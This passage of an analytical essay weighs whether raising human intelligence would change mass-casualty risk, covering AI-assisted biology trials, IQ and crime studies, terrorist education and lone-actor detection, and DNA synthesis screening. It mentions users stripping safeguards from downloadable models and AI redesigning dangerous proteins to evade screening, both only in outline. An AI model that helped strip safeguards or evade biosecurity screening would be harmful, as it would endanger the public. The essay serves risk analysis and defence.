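An AI model is an imperfect stand-in for higher intelligence. It gives beginners specialist answers, but they often can't tell good answers from bad ones. A more intelligent person would probably be better at spotting mistakes and working out why an experiment had failed, but would start without the specialist knowledge. Hong and colleagues found no sign that models helped people with high reasoning scores more than people with low ones, but they could test this only on the cell-growing task, and the trial was too small to settle the question.

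A company can make its AI model refuse dangerous requests, and it can watch for suspicious users and cut them off, but nobody can control a person's own mind this way. Companies' control over AI is limited, however, because some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and users can remove the safeguards from those copies.

A company can offer an improved AI model to millions of people on the day it finishes testing, whereas embryo selection takes a generation to have a small effect. But greater intelligence would help a person with everything they did, including tasks that no AI company had thought to test its models on.

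For these reasons, neither the weak results of the 2025 trial nor the large gains on computer-based tasks show how dangerous smarter attackers would be. The trials are most useful for showing where the obstacles lie. Extra knowledge helps beginners a lot with written problems but only a little in the laboratory, at least when that knowledge comes from a model that makes mistakes.

### How quickly the results date

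OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 during Hong and colleagues' trial, which ended in August 2025. Both companies had newer models by the time the results appeared in February 2026. GovAI's essay recommends repeating such trials about every six months.

AI agents can now also do some of the work that participants had to do themselves. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that agents based on language models can increasingly do some biological design work without help. They also let experts test many more designs. A trial that measures how well a beginner follows a chatbot's advice would miss both effects.

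Automated laboratories could eventually reduce the need for hands-on laboratory skill. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments through Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that offers automated laboratory work to customers. Experts told NTI that such laboratories can automate particular procedures but can't yet switch flexibly between different kinds of task. The company operating the laboratory can also check what its customers are doing, a safeguard that a private laboratory lacks.

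If AI and automation continue to improve, machines may supply most of the technical skill that a higher IQ would have given an attacker by the time today's selected embryos are adults. A few extra IQ points would then add little to what a malicious person could do. The main remaining obstacles would be access to materials, the need for secrecy and any restrictions that governments and companies place on the machines.

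## Whether greater intelligence reduces crime

Men who score low on intelligence tests commit much more recorded crime than men who score high. The best evidence comes from the Nordic countries, where compulsory military service meant that nearly every man took an intelligence test at about 18. Researchers can link these scores to national crime records. It is less clear how much of the difference intelligence causes, or whether making everybody more intelligent would reduce crime.

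### Test scores and convictions

Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime …*, compared the cognitive ability scores of 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975 with their records of violent crime up to 2009. The scores are in stanines, a scale from 1 to 9 with an average of 5, where each step equals 7.5 IQ points. Among men with brothers in the data, those with no violent conviction averaged 5.2 and those with a violent conviction averaged 3.8, a gap of about 10 IQ points. The pattern extends to homicide, as men convicted of it averaged 3.6.

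Frisell and colleagues summarised the pattern with a probit model, which uses the bell curve to turn a score into a probability. Among the full brothers they studied, 6.6% had a violent conviction, and the results for that group imply roughly

chance of conviction = Φ(−1.60 − 0.19 × d)

where d is the number of stanines by which a man scores above average. This gives about 20% for men in the lowest category, 5.5% for an average man and 1% for men in the highest. The true rates at both ends were slightly lower.

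The Norwegian figures are similar. In *Initiation into crime*, Galloway and Pudney (2011) studied men born between 1977 and 1981, using police charges instead of convictions. At its peak, the risk of a first charge was 6 to 17 times higher in the lowest ability group than in the highest, depending on the type of crime. For violent crime, the ratio was still 7.7 after they adjusted for family background, divorce, bereavement and where the men grew up.

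Crime may not keep falling at the highest levels of intelligence. *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort* (Schwartz, Savolainen and colleagues, 2015) examined men born in Finland in 1987. *Dull minds and criminal acts* (Thompson, 2015) gives the sample as 21,513 and quotes the study's finding that men in the lowest three intelligence categories were 3.6 times as likely as those in the highest three to have a felony conviction by age 21. Crime fell almost in a straight line as scores rose, but *Smarter People Commit Less Crime* (Stewart-Williams) notes that the decline seemed to level off or even slightly reverse among the highest scorers.

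That reversal may be due to chance. The top stanine normally holds about 4% of people, or roughly 860 of the Finnish men, and few of them had convictions. In the much larger Swedish sample, violent crime kept falling across the whole scale. But the top stanine begins at an IQ of about 126, so neither study shows what happens above 145. The Swedish sample probably included about 950 men at that level, but the scale groups them with the other 27,000 or so in the top stanine.

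### Comparing brothers

Men with high intelligence scores may commit less crime for reasons other than intelligence, such as growing up in calmer homes. Comparing brothers removes much of this problem, because brothers usually share parents, a home and a neighbourhood. If the brother with the higher score is still less likely to commit a violent crime, the background they share can't explain the difference.

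Frisell and colleagues examined about 140,000 pairs of brothers. The table gives the model's coefficient for each kind of pair. A coefficient further below zero means that violent convictions fall more steeply as scores rise.

| Kind of pair | Ignoring family ties | Comparing brothers with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Half-brothers raised apart | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Half-brothers raised together | −0.18 | −0.13 |
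| Full brothers | −0.19 | −0.10 |

The link weakens as brothers share more, so family background seems to explain part of it. About half of the link remains among full brothers. The true share is probably higher, because random error in test scores weakens the measured link more when the two people being compared are alike. Frisell and colleagues calculated that this error alone would probably have weakened the full-brother coefficient to between −0.14 and −0.17. The observed −0.10 is 60 to 70% of that.

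If the smaller coefficient is causal, raising an average man's IQ by 15 points would lower his chance of a conviction for a violent crime by about a third, from 5.5% to 3.6%. A 5-point gain would lower it by about an eighth.

A strong association can disappear when siblings are compared. In a Finnish study of more than 650,000 people, *No causal associations between childhood family income and subsequent psychiatric disorders*, each extra $15,000 of family income was associated with a 23% lower risk of arrest for violent crime, but siblings who grew up with different family incomes did not differ in risk. The association between intelligence and crime does not disappear entirely in sibling comparisons.

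The link between intelligence and crime that remains when full brothers are compared may still not be entirely causal. Brothers differ in many of their genes, and Frisell and colleagues point out that inherited impulsiveness could explain the link, since brothers probably resemble each other about as much in impulsiveness as in intelligence. This matters less for embryo selection, because parents are choosing among potential siblings and a higher-scoring embryo might also have linked traits such as self-control, but it matters a great deal for a drug or implant that raised only intelligence.

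### Schooling and lead

Researchers have also studied laws that kept some people in school longer than others, regardless of their character. *The Effect of Education on Crime* (Lochner and Moretti, 2004) used changes in American states' compulsory schooling laws to estimate that an extra year of school lowered the chance of being in prison by about 0.1 percentage points for white men and 0.4 for black men. Survey data indicated that people who stayed in school longer committed fewer crimes, and were not just better at avoiding arrest.

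Sweden gradually introduced a reform between 1949 and 1962 that added one or two years of compulsory schooling and stopped sorting pupils into different schools after sixth grade. *The Effect of Education on Criminal Convictions and Incarceration* (Hjalmarsson, Holmlund and Lindquist, 2015) found that the extra schooling significantly reduced men's convictions. *The Effect of Education Policy on Crime* (Ahrsjö, Meghir and colleagues, 2012, revised 2025) estimated in its revised version that the reform lowered the share of men with a conviction by 1.5 percentage points, from about a third. The conviction rate among these men's sons also fell by 0.8 points, from 23.5%. The paper found no clear effect on prison sentences, which Swedish courts reserve for more serious crimes.

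The reform raised fathers' scores on the army's cognitive tests by 0.14 standard deviations, or about 2 IQ points. Based on the comparison of brothers, a gain of that size should reduce violent convictions by about 5%, and the reform reduced convictions of all kinds by about 4%. The similarity of these figures doesn't show that intelligence was responsible, because fathers' scores for psychological fitness rose slightly more than their cognitive scores, and they also earned more and were more likely to get white-collar jobs. Any of these changes could have reduced their convictions.

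School can also reduce crime by keeping teenagers out of trouble, even if they learn little there. *Why does education reduce crime?* (Bell, Costa and Machin, 2022) studied American states that raised the school leaving age between 1980 and 2010. Crime fell, but not mainly because people were better educated. The research institute IZA describes the paper's explanation as "dynamic incapacitation", meaning that teenagers who are kept out of trouble tend to stay out of it later. *Education and criminal behavior* (2015) found that a Swedish reform that lengthened vocational courses reduced property crime but did not significantly reduce violent crime. Most of the reduction in property crime came during the added third year, when the students would still have been in class.

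The Perry Preschool experiment in Michigan suggests that early education can reduce crime without permanently raising IQ, though its sample was small. In the 1960s, researchers randomly assigned 123 poor children to a preschool programme or a control group. The programme initially raised the children's IQs, but most of the gain disappeared within a few years. By age 40, 36% of those who had attended had been arrested five or more times, compared with 55% of the control group.

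Lead raises similar difficulties because it harms self-control as well as intelligence. In 2022, Anthony Higney and colleagues pooled 24 studies and concluded that lead increases crime, though publication bias had exaggerated estimates of the effect. They estimated that falling lead pollution might account for 7 to 28% of the decline in American homicide. Hans Grönqvist and colleagues followed about 800,000 Swedish children through the phase-out of leaded petrol, and reported in 2020 that changes in noncognitive skills explained a sizeable share of lead's effect on crime. In 2018, Amber Beckley and colleagues found that childhood lead exposure was only weakly related to later offending in New Zealand, where richer children had as much lead in their blood as poorer ones. Poverty may therefore explain part of the stronger link found elsewhere.

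This evidence supports banning leaded petrol and keeping children in school, but it doesn't show that an embryo chosen for its predicted IQ would grow into a less violent adult.

### Clever offenders

Court records miss people who get away with their crimes, and clever offenders may do so more often. Oleson and Chappell therefore surveyed 465 people with high IQs and 756 with average IQs about eight acts that the researchers classed as violent, including robbery, serious assault, homicide and constructing an explosive device. The high-IQ group reported more offending and more arrests, but fewer convictions.

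This is much weaker evidence than the Nordic studies, which it seems to contradict. Oleson recruited many of the high-IQ group through a society for people with very high scores, and people who join such a society and answer questions about their crimes may not be typical of people with high IQs. The study also counts carrying a concealed weapon and attempting suicide as violent acts. Nobody could check the answers, which is a serious problem for rare crimes. If one person in 1,000 had built a bomb, a group of 465 would probably include one such person or none, and a few people giving false answers as a joke could multiply the apparent rate several times.

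The survey is more useful as a warning that convictions may undercount crimes by intelligent people. Its high-IQ group had more arrests but fewer convictions, as we would expect if clever people were better at talking their way out of trouble or could afford better lawyers. Frisell and colleagues also think that part of the link they found arises because less able offenders are easier to identify and do worse under interrogation.

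Abler offenders' skill at avoiding conviction is unlikely to be the whole explanation. To account for the gap between 20% and 1% in Sweden, the ablest offenders would have to be about 20 times less likely than the least able to ever be convicted. Galloway and Pudney cite a 1988 study by Terrie Moffitt and Phil Silva, which compared young New Zealanders who admitted to similar amounts of crime. Those the police had caught did not differ significantly in IQ from those they hadn't, and both groups scored below people who had committed no crimes.

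### Relative and absolute intelligence

All these studies compare people who are more intelligent with others who are less so. They can't tell us whether a man commits less crime because he thinks well or because he thinks better than the people he competes with. Suppose that a person's risk of offending depends on both:

risk = a − A × (own score) − R × (own score − average score)

Intelligence may affect crime both through its absolute level and through how far ahead of others it puts a person. Studies that compare people at the same time, including studies of brothers, can estimate only the sum of these two effects. If everyone gained 15 IQ points, nobody's lead over the average would change, so the gain would reduce crime only through the effect of absolute intelligence.

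How much a general gain in intelligence would reduce crime depends on how intelligence prevents crime. If it helps people foresee consequences or settle arguments without fighting, a gain for everyone should help. If it mainly helps people win university places and good jobs, a general gain might only raise the standard needed to get them. Galloway and Pudney show with an economic model that poor prospects in legal work could alone lead less able teenagers to crime, even if they reasoned as well as anyone about the choice. A general gain could still improve those prospects, because a more capable workforce would produce more, so wages could rise even for people at the bottom.

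Evidence from school reforms can't separate the effects of absolute and relative gains either. Swedes who attended the new schools competed for work with others who hadn't, so they gained in both ways.

The Flynn effect, the long rise in IQ scores, looks like a better test because it occurred across whole populations. In Norway it had essentially ended by the mid-1990s, while crime continued to rise. Among men born in 1977, 4.8% were charged with a violent crime between the ages of 15 and 23, compared with 5.8% of those born in 1981, though the later group's scores were no worse.

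But even a real effect of absolute intelligence would be hard to see in crime trends. At the rate Bailey cites, Americans gained about 6 IQ points between 1960 and 1980, while their murder rate doubled. If the link between intelligence and violent crime among brothers came entirely from absolute intelligence, the gain would have reduced violent crime by about 15%, which other causes could easily have hidden. Lochner (2010), in *Education Policy and Crime*, likewise finds that schooling reduces crime but that education policy was not a major cause of American crime trends over the previous 25 years. The trends rule out rising scores as the dominant influence on crime rates, but are consistent with a modest effect or none.

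So a general gain of 15 points might reduce violent crime by anywhere from nothing to about a third. If A and R were equal, the reduction would be a little under a fifth.

### Planned mass killing

No study of ordinary crime could detect an effect on mass killing, because too few people are willing to attempt it. If one man in a million were willing, the 700,514 Swedish men would probably include one or none. Any conclusion about such people has to come from the reasons intelligence reduces other crimes, and several of those reasons apply poorly to mass killers.

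Better self-control prevents fights and robberies committed on impulse, but an attack prepared for months is not impulsive. Good career prospects deter teenagers from stealing, but they matter little to someone who expects to die in the attack. Foresight does not deter a mass killer, who wants the consequences that would put other people off. Terrorists are also often better educated than ordinary criminals.

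The link with IQ is also concentrated among offenders whose bad behaviour began in childhood and persisted. *Evaluating and reformulating the developmental taxonomic theory of antisocial behaviour* cites early research in which these delinquents scored 17 IQ points below other young people, while those who offended only as teenagers scored 1 point below. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, had a long scientific career and resembled neither group.

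Callousness may not decline as intelligence rises, either. According to *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample*, research has generally found only a weak association between intelligence and psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by a lack of empathy and remorse. A more intelligent population might therefore contain about as many psychopaths as before.

Some would-be mass killers resemble ordinary violent offenders, with histories of assault, failure at school and unemployment. Greater intelligence might keep a few of them from violence. An estimate that a 15-point gain in IQ would reduce the risk of mass killing by a third therefore seems high, and the true effect could be close to zero. There is too little evidence on people with very high IQs to rule out a small increase in risk among them.

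## Whether greater intelligence would leave fewer would-be mass killers

Greater intelligence might reduce the number of would-be mass killers if it removed some people's reasons for wanting a catastrophe. Researchers' knowledge of people who want to kill thousands comes from case histories and small samples of terrorists, most of whom had much more limited aims.

### Who would want a catastrophe

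In *Agential Risks*, Torres imagines a world in which everyone has a "doomsday button" and asks who would press it. If the button killed all of humanity, the person pressing it would have to want both their own death and everyone else's, and most terrorists don't. Torres points out in *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) that the Irish Republican Army, for example, could not have won Northern Ireland by wiping out humanity. Even suicide bombers usually hope that their own people will benefit. A few more people might press a button that ended civilisation but left survivors.

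Torres describes several types of people who might press such a button. Apocalyptic terrorists believe they are fighting God's enemies at the end of history. Islamic State, for example, expected a decisive battle against "Roman" armies at Dabiq, a small town in Syria. In Slate, Torres suggests that enhancement could weaken such beliefs by helping people understand how others see the world. But trained scientists believed Aum Shinrikyo's prophecies, and intelligent people can be good at explaining away failed predictions. When Islamic State lost Dabiq in 2016 after little fighting, its propagandists said the real battle would come later.

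Torres thinks the most numerous type is probably the "idiosyncratic" actor, who has a personal grievance. Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold, who killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999, had hoped to rival the Oklahoma City bombing. Their largest bombs, which could have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria, failed to explode. Torres attributes the attack to revenge on bullies, but other writers dispute this. Better reasoning might have helped the boys imagine a life after school, but if their motive had stayed the same, greater technical ability might have helped them build bombs that worked.

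Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder, had a grudge against his town over a zoning dispute. In 2004 he armoured a bulldozer, spent two hours demolishing buildings and then shot himself. Nobody else died. Torres asks what someone like Heemeyer might do with a grudge against civilisation.

Negative utilitarians believe that the aim of morality is to minimise suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that the view seems to recommend destroying humanity, since people who don't exist can't suffer. Most people drawn to it reject violence, but in 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus, who held the related belief that it is wrong to bring people into existence without their consent, bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing only himself. More intelligent people might find better objections to such arguments, but they might also be more likely to come across the arguments and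 take them seriously.

### Ted Kaczynski

Greater intelligence may not dissuade radical environmentalists, because much of what they believe is true. James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel's headquarters near Washington in 2010, wanted people to stop having children. A better grasp of ecology would not have refuted his belief that humans are destroying the natural world. Torres warns that enhancement could even strengthen such motives by making people more aware of the damage.

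Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", is the clearest example of a highly intelligent person with a destructive aim. He entered Harvard at 16 and later taught mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley. Between 1978 and 1995 he posted or planted 16 bombs, which killed three people and injured 23. He scored 167 on an IQ test as a schoolboy and 136 during a psychiatric examination in 1998, and even the lower score is above that of 99% of people.

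Kaczynski wanted to bring down industrial civilisation, and Torres thinks he would probably have pressed a button that did so, though he did not want to kill everyone. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was appalled by Kaczynski's crimes but impressed by his writing about the dangers of technology. Both men were very able and found some of the same arguments persuasive, but only Kaczynski killed anyone.

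A still more intelligent Kaczynski might have realised that posting bombs would not end industrial society. He could then have given up violence or looked for a more destructive method. The second possibility is harder to dismiss because he described his motive in his private journals as personal revenge, and correcting his views on technology would not necessarily have removed that motive. The psychiatrist who examined him provisionally diagnosed paranoid schizophrenia, a diagnosis he rejected.

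A brilliant attacker won't necessarily kill on a huge scale. Kaczynski killed three people in 17 years, fewer than some gunmen have killed in a minute. His case alone also can't show how common brilliant attackers are.

### Education and violent groups

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, George W. Bush, Al Gore and others called for more aid and education to reduce terrorism. In *Education, Poverty and Terrorism* (2003), Krueger and Malečková found little reason to expect this to work.

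Some of their evidence comes from a poll of 1,357 Palestinians in December 2001, during a violent period of the conflict with Israel. Most people at every level of education supported armed attacks on Israeli targets. Supporters outnumbered opponents by 68 percentage points among those educated beyond secondary school, and by 46 points among those who could not read. Supporting such attacks is very different from wanting to carry one out, let alone wanting to kill on a vast scale.

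Krueger and Malečková also studied 129 fighters from Hezbollah, the Lebanese militant movement, who died between 1982 and 1994. They could find the education level of only 78, and they compared those 78 with 120,796 Lebanese people of similar age.

| Highest level of schooling | Lebanese aged 15 to 38 | Hezbollah fighters |
|---|---|---|
| Illiterate | 6% | 0% |
| Literate, but no school level given | 7% | 22% |
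| Primary school | 23% | 17% |
| Preparatory school | 26% | 14% |
| Secondary school | 23% | 33% |
| University or higher | 15% | 14% |

The fighters were more likely to have reached secondary school, though the nine-point difference amounts to about seven people, and they were no more likely to have gone to university. Most of them died in guerrilla warfare, and only three in suicide attacks, so they are a poor guide to people who want to massacre civilians.

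A third group consisted of 27 Israelis involved in the Jewish Underground, whose attacks killed 23 Palestinians in the early 1980s. They included engineers, teachers, a chemist and a combat pilot. Krueger and Malečková did not compare them systematically with other Israelis.

Krueger and Malečková suggest that terrorism resembles a violent form of political activity. Educated people are more likely to take part in politics, because doing so requires interest in a cause and some knowledge of it. If Krueger and Malečková are right, greater intelligence could make a few people more willing to kill for a cause, even without an organisation to recruit them.

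### Why so many engineers

In *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?*, Gambetta and Hertog (2009) listed 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world. They could determine the education of 284, of whom 196, or 69%, had gone to university. Even if none of the other 120 had gone, the share would be 49%, far above the roughly 12% of young people who enrolled in higher education in the Arab world in the 1980s.

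Of the 178 members of violent Islamist groups whose subject Gambetta and Hertog could identify, 78 (44%) had studied engineering, compared with about 18% of male students in their home countries. Engineering, medicine and science courses are all hard to get into in those countries. Yet Gambetta and Hertog counted 78 engineers and only 23 people with degrees in medicine, pharmacology or science in the violent groups, compared with 59 and 88 in non-violent Islamist groups. Students of roughly similar academic ability therefore ended up in violent groups at very different rates, which suggests that something other than ability made the difference.

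Gambetta and Hertog propose that many militants are engineers because engineering attracts more people who like order and clear answers, and because many engineers in the Muslim world became frustrated when they could not find work that matched their training. Saudi Arabia fits the second reason. Engineers had better prospects there, and only 2 of 20 Saudi militants whose subject was on record had studied engineering. Gambetta and Hertog reject the explanation that terrorists need technical skills, because only a few specialists make bombs and many of the engineers in Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement, were managers.

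The evidence about engineers' outlook is indirect. In a 1984 survey of American academics, 46% of male engineers were both religious and conservative, compared with 11% of male social scientists. Left-wing terrorist groups outside the Muslim world attracted many graduates but almost no engineers. *Engineers of Jihad* (Gambetta and Hertog, 2018) concludes that Islamist and right-wing extremism have more in common with each other than with left-wing extremism. A person's way of thinking may therefore influence which violent cause appeals to them, whatever their intelligence.

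If a country enhanced its young people's abilities without creating better jobs for them, more of them could end up frustrated in their ambitions and feeling cheated. The link between education and violence also varies from place to place. Among 265 Islamic extremists in Western countries, Gambetta and Hertog found only 33 who had been to university, and about a fifth of the 265 had a criminal background.

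### Recruiters' choices

Terrorist groups choose their members. A Hamas leader told the relief worker Nasra Hassan that "hordes of young men" wanted suicide missions and that it was difficult to select only a few. Krueger and Malečková think recruiters prefer educated candidates because education suggests commitment and the ability to carry out a plan.

This preference could explain a large difference in education by itself. Benmelech and Berrebi (2007), in *Human Capital and the Productivity of Suicide Bombers*, examined 148 Palestinian suicide bombers who carried out or attempted attacks between 2000 and 2005. About 18% had studied beyond high school, compared with 8% of Palestinians. Suppose that educated people were no more willing than others to volunteer, but that recruiters accepted them 2.5 times as often. Out of every 100 volunteers, 8 would be educated and 92 would not, and the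 educated share of those accepted would be

(8 × 2.5) / (8 × 2.5 + 92) = 18%

If recruiters accepted educated volunteers five times as often as others, educated people would be overrepresented in terrorist groups even if they were only half as willing to volunteer. The education of people who join these groups is therefore weak evidence of whether education makes people more or less willing to kill.

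Lone actors don't have to be accepted by a group, so findings about members of organisations can't simply be applied to them. Someone whom every group would reject as unstable or incompetent can still attack alone, and a very able person can do so without persuading a recruiter.

### Whether abler attackers kill more people

Benmelech and Berrebi also provide rare evidence on how an attacker's ability affects the outcome. The organisations tended to send older bombers to larger cities, and each extra year of age raised the chance of a target in a city of more than 50,000 people by 4 percentage points. Education had no clear effect on the size of the city a bomber was sent to, but educated bombers were 14 percentage points less likely to attack military targets. Attacks on civilians killed an average of 5 people, compared with 0.3 for attacks on military targets.

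Educated bombers also failed less often. By Benmelech and Berrebi's figures, about 3 of the 27 educated bombers failed or were caught, compared with 39 of the other 121. Educated bombers may have been more competent, or organisations may have given them missions with a better chance of success.

Benmelech and Berrebi write that in large cities an educated bomber killed roughly four to six more people than an uneducated one. Their own regression implies a smaller difference. For bombers of the same age and otherwise similar attacks, it gives

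extra deaths for an educated bomber = −2.34 + 3.99 × L

where L is 1 for a large city and 0 for a smaller place. The lower figure of four comes from the second term alone. Adding both terms gives 1.65 extra deaths in a large city. If we leave out the bombers who failed, the same calculation gives 1.15. With only 27 educated bombers, differences this small could easily be due to chance. Age seems to have mattered at least as much, since a 25-year-old killed about two more people in a large city than an 18-year-old did.

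Greater ability therefore seems to have made these attacks somewhat deadlier, mainly because fewer of them failed. But the organisations supplied the bombs and usually planned the missions, which limited how much a bomber's own ability mattered. It might matter more for a lone attacker, who has to do everything. Education and age are also only rough measures of intelligence. Older bombers, for example, may have been calmer rather than more intelligent.

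### People who act alone

In *Lone-actor terrorism*, a review of the research, Gill concludes that lone-actor terrorists share no social or demographic profile. Some left school early, while others, like Kaczynski, had doctorates. Gill also concludes that they look and behave much like mass murderers who have no political cause. In 2014 Gill and two colleagues reported that about two in five of 119 lone actors were unemployed and a similar share had a previous criminal conviction. In these respects, lone actors are more like ordinary offenders than the educated recruits of Hezbollah or Hamas are. Schuurman and Carthy caution in *Who Commits Terrorism Alone?* (2023) that research comparing lone actors with group members still relies on small samples and covers a narrow range of ideologies and countries.

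Mental illness is much more common among lone actors than among members of terrorist groups. HuffPost describes a study of right-wing offenders in which 40% of those acting alone had a mental illness, compared with 7.6% of those in organisations. Two researchers at University College London compared 119 lone-actor terrorists with 119 group members and found that the odds of mental illness were about 13 times higher among the lone actors. Groups may turn away people who seem unstable, which would widen the gap. Most people with a mental illness never attack anyone, so mental illness alone can't explain the attacks.

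Greater intelligence might slightly reduce the number of dangerous people by making schizophrenia less common. In 2015 Kenneth Kendler and colleagues studied 1.2 million Swedish men and found that the risk of schizophrenia was about 4% higher for each one-point decrease in IQ. But low scores can be an early sign of the illness, so raising intelligence might not prevent it.

The people most similar to the would-be mass killers considered here are those who have tried to use chemical or biological weapons. *Anatomizing Chemical and Biological Non-State Adversaries* (Ackerman, Bale and colleagues, 2014) profiled 215 such perpetrators, of whom half were lone actors and the rest small cells or organisations. Criminal motives such as extortion were the most common, followed by personal and religious ones. Among the 60 perpetrators involved with biological agents, however, personal or idiosyncratic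 motives were more common than criminal ones. Better reasoning might do little to dissuade someone motivated by a private grudge.

Ackerman and colleagues also compiled data on 426 named individuals, including members of organisations. Their average age was 38, compared with 21 for the Palestinian suicide bombers. Of the 74 whose education was on record, 73% had some higher education and 45% had at least begun a postgraduate degree. Because the education of the other 352 is unknown, the share of all 426 with some higher education could be anywhere from 13% to 95%. Some of the educated people also belonged to organisations that had chosen them for their skills.

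In discussion, the research team judged disgruntled scientists and technicians to be the greatest threat for both chemical and biological attacks up to 2022. The team had scored the other potential attackers against a list of warning signs, but left scientists out because their motives were too varied. Disgruntled scientists and technicians are already well educated, and they share no particular false belief that better reasoning could correct.

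### False beliefs and independent aims

Harris argues that prejudice usually rests on false beliefs, so better reasoning should weaken it. Torres draws on an opposing idea, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any ultimate aim. Bostrom proposed it for artificial minds, and the standard example is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

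Harris's view is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because he could be right about many extremists even if some brilliant people remained murderous. The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and Kaczynski shows that a very able person can have a destructive aim. It does not establish how often this happens among people, most of whom have a capacity for sympathy and an interest in staying alive.

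The effect of greater intelligence depends on how many would-be mass killers want to kill because of a belief that better reasoning would change. Suppose half of them do, and a general gain in intelligence corrects the belief in one case out of five. The number of would-be killers would then fall by 10%. If only a tenth of them had such a belief, it would fall by 2%. Enhancement could also create new would-be killers by making people more aware of suffering or environmental damage, which would offset some of the reduction.

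No study has measured these proportions. Research on terrorists covers people who have already joined a group or planned an attack, so it misses anyone who considered violence but reasoned their way out of it. It also measures education much more often than intelligence, and very few of the people studied wanted to kill thousands.

For now, it is reasonable to assume that a general gain in intelligence would leave the share of people willing to attempt mass murder about the same. A small fall seems more likely than a small rise, because lone actors have much in common with ordinary offenders, and recruiters' preferences could explain much of the extra education among members of terrorist groups.

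## Whether defence gains as much as attack

A general gain in intelligence would also reach police officers, regulators, doctors and vaccine researchers. If the share of people willing to kill stays about the same, the outcome depends on how much these defenders gain compared with attackers. Defenders can notice a plot or keep dangerous materials from the plotter. If both fail, they have to detect the release or outbreak and then limit the harm. Greater intelligence helps them most where they are short of ideas, and less where they lack staff, money, legal powers or political support.

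### Noticing a plot

Lone actors are harder to catch than members of groups because they leave fewer traces, according to CNA (2025), a US research organisation. The police can't intercept messages between conspirators or place an informer among them. But most lone actors tell someone. In their 2014 study of 119 lone actors, Gill and two colleagues found that other people knew of the person's extremist ideology in 79% of cases. In 64%, family or friends knew that the person intended to commit an act of terrorism, and in 58% somebody knew details of the preparations.

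*Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) examined 55 cases more closely, most of them from the same 119. It found that 86% had told others about their extreme convictions and 26% had revealed a specific plan, such as whom they meant to kill. Only 26% were known to have tried to keep the plot secret, and 6% to have protected their data. Preparations typically began months or years before the attack, so there was often time to intervene.

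These figures probably overstate how much lone actors reveal. Schuurman and colleagues chose cases with plenty of information about the planning, and people who talk leave more such information. Investigators also search a person's past much more thoroughly after an attack than anyone does beforehand.

The authorities can notice a plotter and still fail to stop the attack. While the 55 were preparing, the authorities already suspected 27% of them of involvement in terrorism. *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs* recounts that the teenager who murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, England, in 2024 had been referred to government prevention programmes three times before the attack.

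Many of the warnings that work come from the public. Researchers at RAND studied 640 plots for mass attacks in the United States between 1995 and 2020, most of them much cruder than an attack with a biological weapon. More than half failed before they hurt anyone, and tips from the public stopped two-thirds of those, according to Giving Compass. Yet people who are worried about someone are more likely to talk to that person, or do nothing, than to report their concerns.

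If everyone did report their worries, the police would have far too many reports to investigate. In a survey for *The Base Rate Study*, 22.6% of the general public knew of someone with an extremist ideology. If the same were true of Britain's roughly 54 million adults, about 12 million people would have someone to report. British police disrupted 43 late-stage plots between 2017 and December 2024 (Lynch, 2024, *Children as young as 10 identified in terror plots*), or about six a year.

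Collecting more data doesn't necessarily help. The Intercept's *U.S. Mass Surveillance Has No Record of Thwarting Large Terror Attacks* (2015) argued that bulk collection by the National Security Agency had never identified a large plot. Targeted work has a better record. According to the University of Oslo's *Foiled plots*, when European jihadist plots fail, it is mostly because security services intervene, though some plotters make amateurish mistakes or change their minds.

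At this stage defenders are mainly short of staff to follow up warnings, legal grounds to act on them, and people willing to report a friend or a son. Smarter analysts could rank the warnings better, but even a very good analyst will struggle to pick out six plotters from millions of names.

### What abler plotters might hide

A more intelligent plotter might need less help and better understand how the police find people. Schuurman and colleagues warn that the few who don't leak their plans, such as Breivik and Kaczynski, are among the most dangerous. None of these studies measured intelligence, so we can only guess how much a general increase in it would reduce leaks.

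Suppose that 100 people each plot an attack, that 25 of them are careful, and that the police stop 20% of the careful plotters and 60% of the rest. The police would stop 50 plots. If 50 of the 100 were careful, the police would stop 40, and the number of plots that got through would rise from 50 to 60. This loss would be serious, but policing would not collapse, because the police would still catch some careful plotters.

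More intelligent attackers may also still have reasons to reveal their plans or beliefs. Many lone actors want recognition, or approval from people they admire. Kaczynski, one of the cleverest lone attackers on record, told nobody for 17 years, but then insisted that newspapers publish his manifesto. His brother recognised the ideas in it and went to the FBI, which arrested Kaczynski in 1996, after he had killed three people.

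### Controlling materials

Controls on dangerous materials work even if nobody notices the plotter, but they depend on law and political will. The United States had a programme that required high-risk chemical plants to guard their stocks and allowed them to check staff against a terrorist watch list. It expired in July 2023 because the Senate failed to agree on an extension.

DNA synthesis is the most important new case. Companies make DNA to order and post it to laboratories. Many screen orders by comparing each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checking that the customer is legitimate. Screening costs money, so a company that skips it can charge less.

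For this reason, many biosecurity specialists want governments to make screening compulsory, and progress has been slow:

- In 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework under which federally funded researchers would buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version.
- The British government published screening guidance in October 2024, but it is voluntary.
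- In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would impose legal duties on sellers of synthetic DNA.
- In early 2026 the US senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to make screening a legal requirement.

Good ideas can help defenders too. In October 2025, researchers led by a team at Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software missed them. They found this weakness before any known attacker used it. Before publishing, they warned the companies and helped to write a patch. It caught about 97% of the redesigned versions most likely to work, though it only helps at companies that screen.

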